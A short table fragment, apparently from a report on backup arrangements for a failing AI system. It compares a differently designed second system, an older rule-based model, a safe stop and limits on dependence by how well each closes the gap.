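|---|---|---|---|
| Second system of a different design | Closes it if the system can carry the full load | Closes it if the system is already running | Closes it if the system is as accurate and its errors differ |
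| Older, smaller or rule-based model | Usually closes it | Closes it if the model runs locally and is ready | Narrows it at best |
| Safe stop | Leaves it open, and the work waits | Removes the danger if a safe state is within reach | Prevents bad results but provides no good ones |
| Limit on dependence | Stops it growing, at the cost of normal service or extra staff | Closes it only if the limit preserves enough time to respond, as wider aircraft spacing does | Slows the loss of human skill but can't match a better model |
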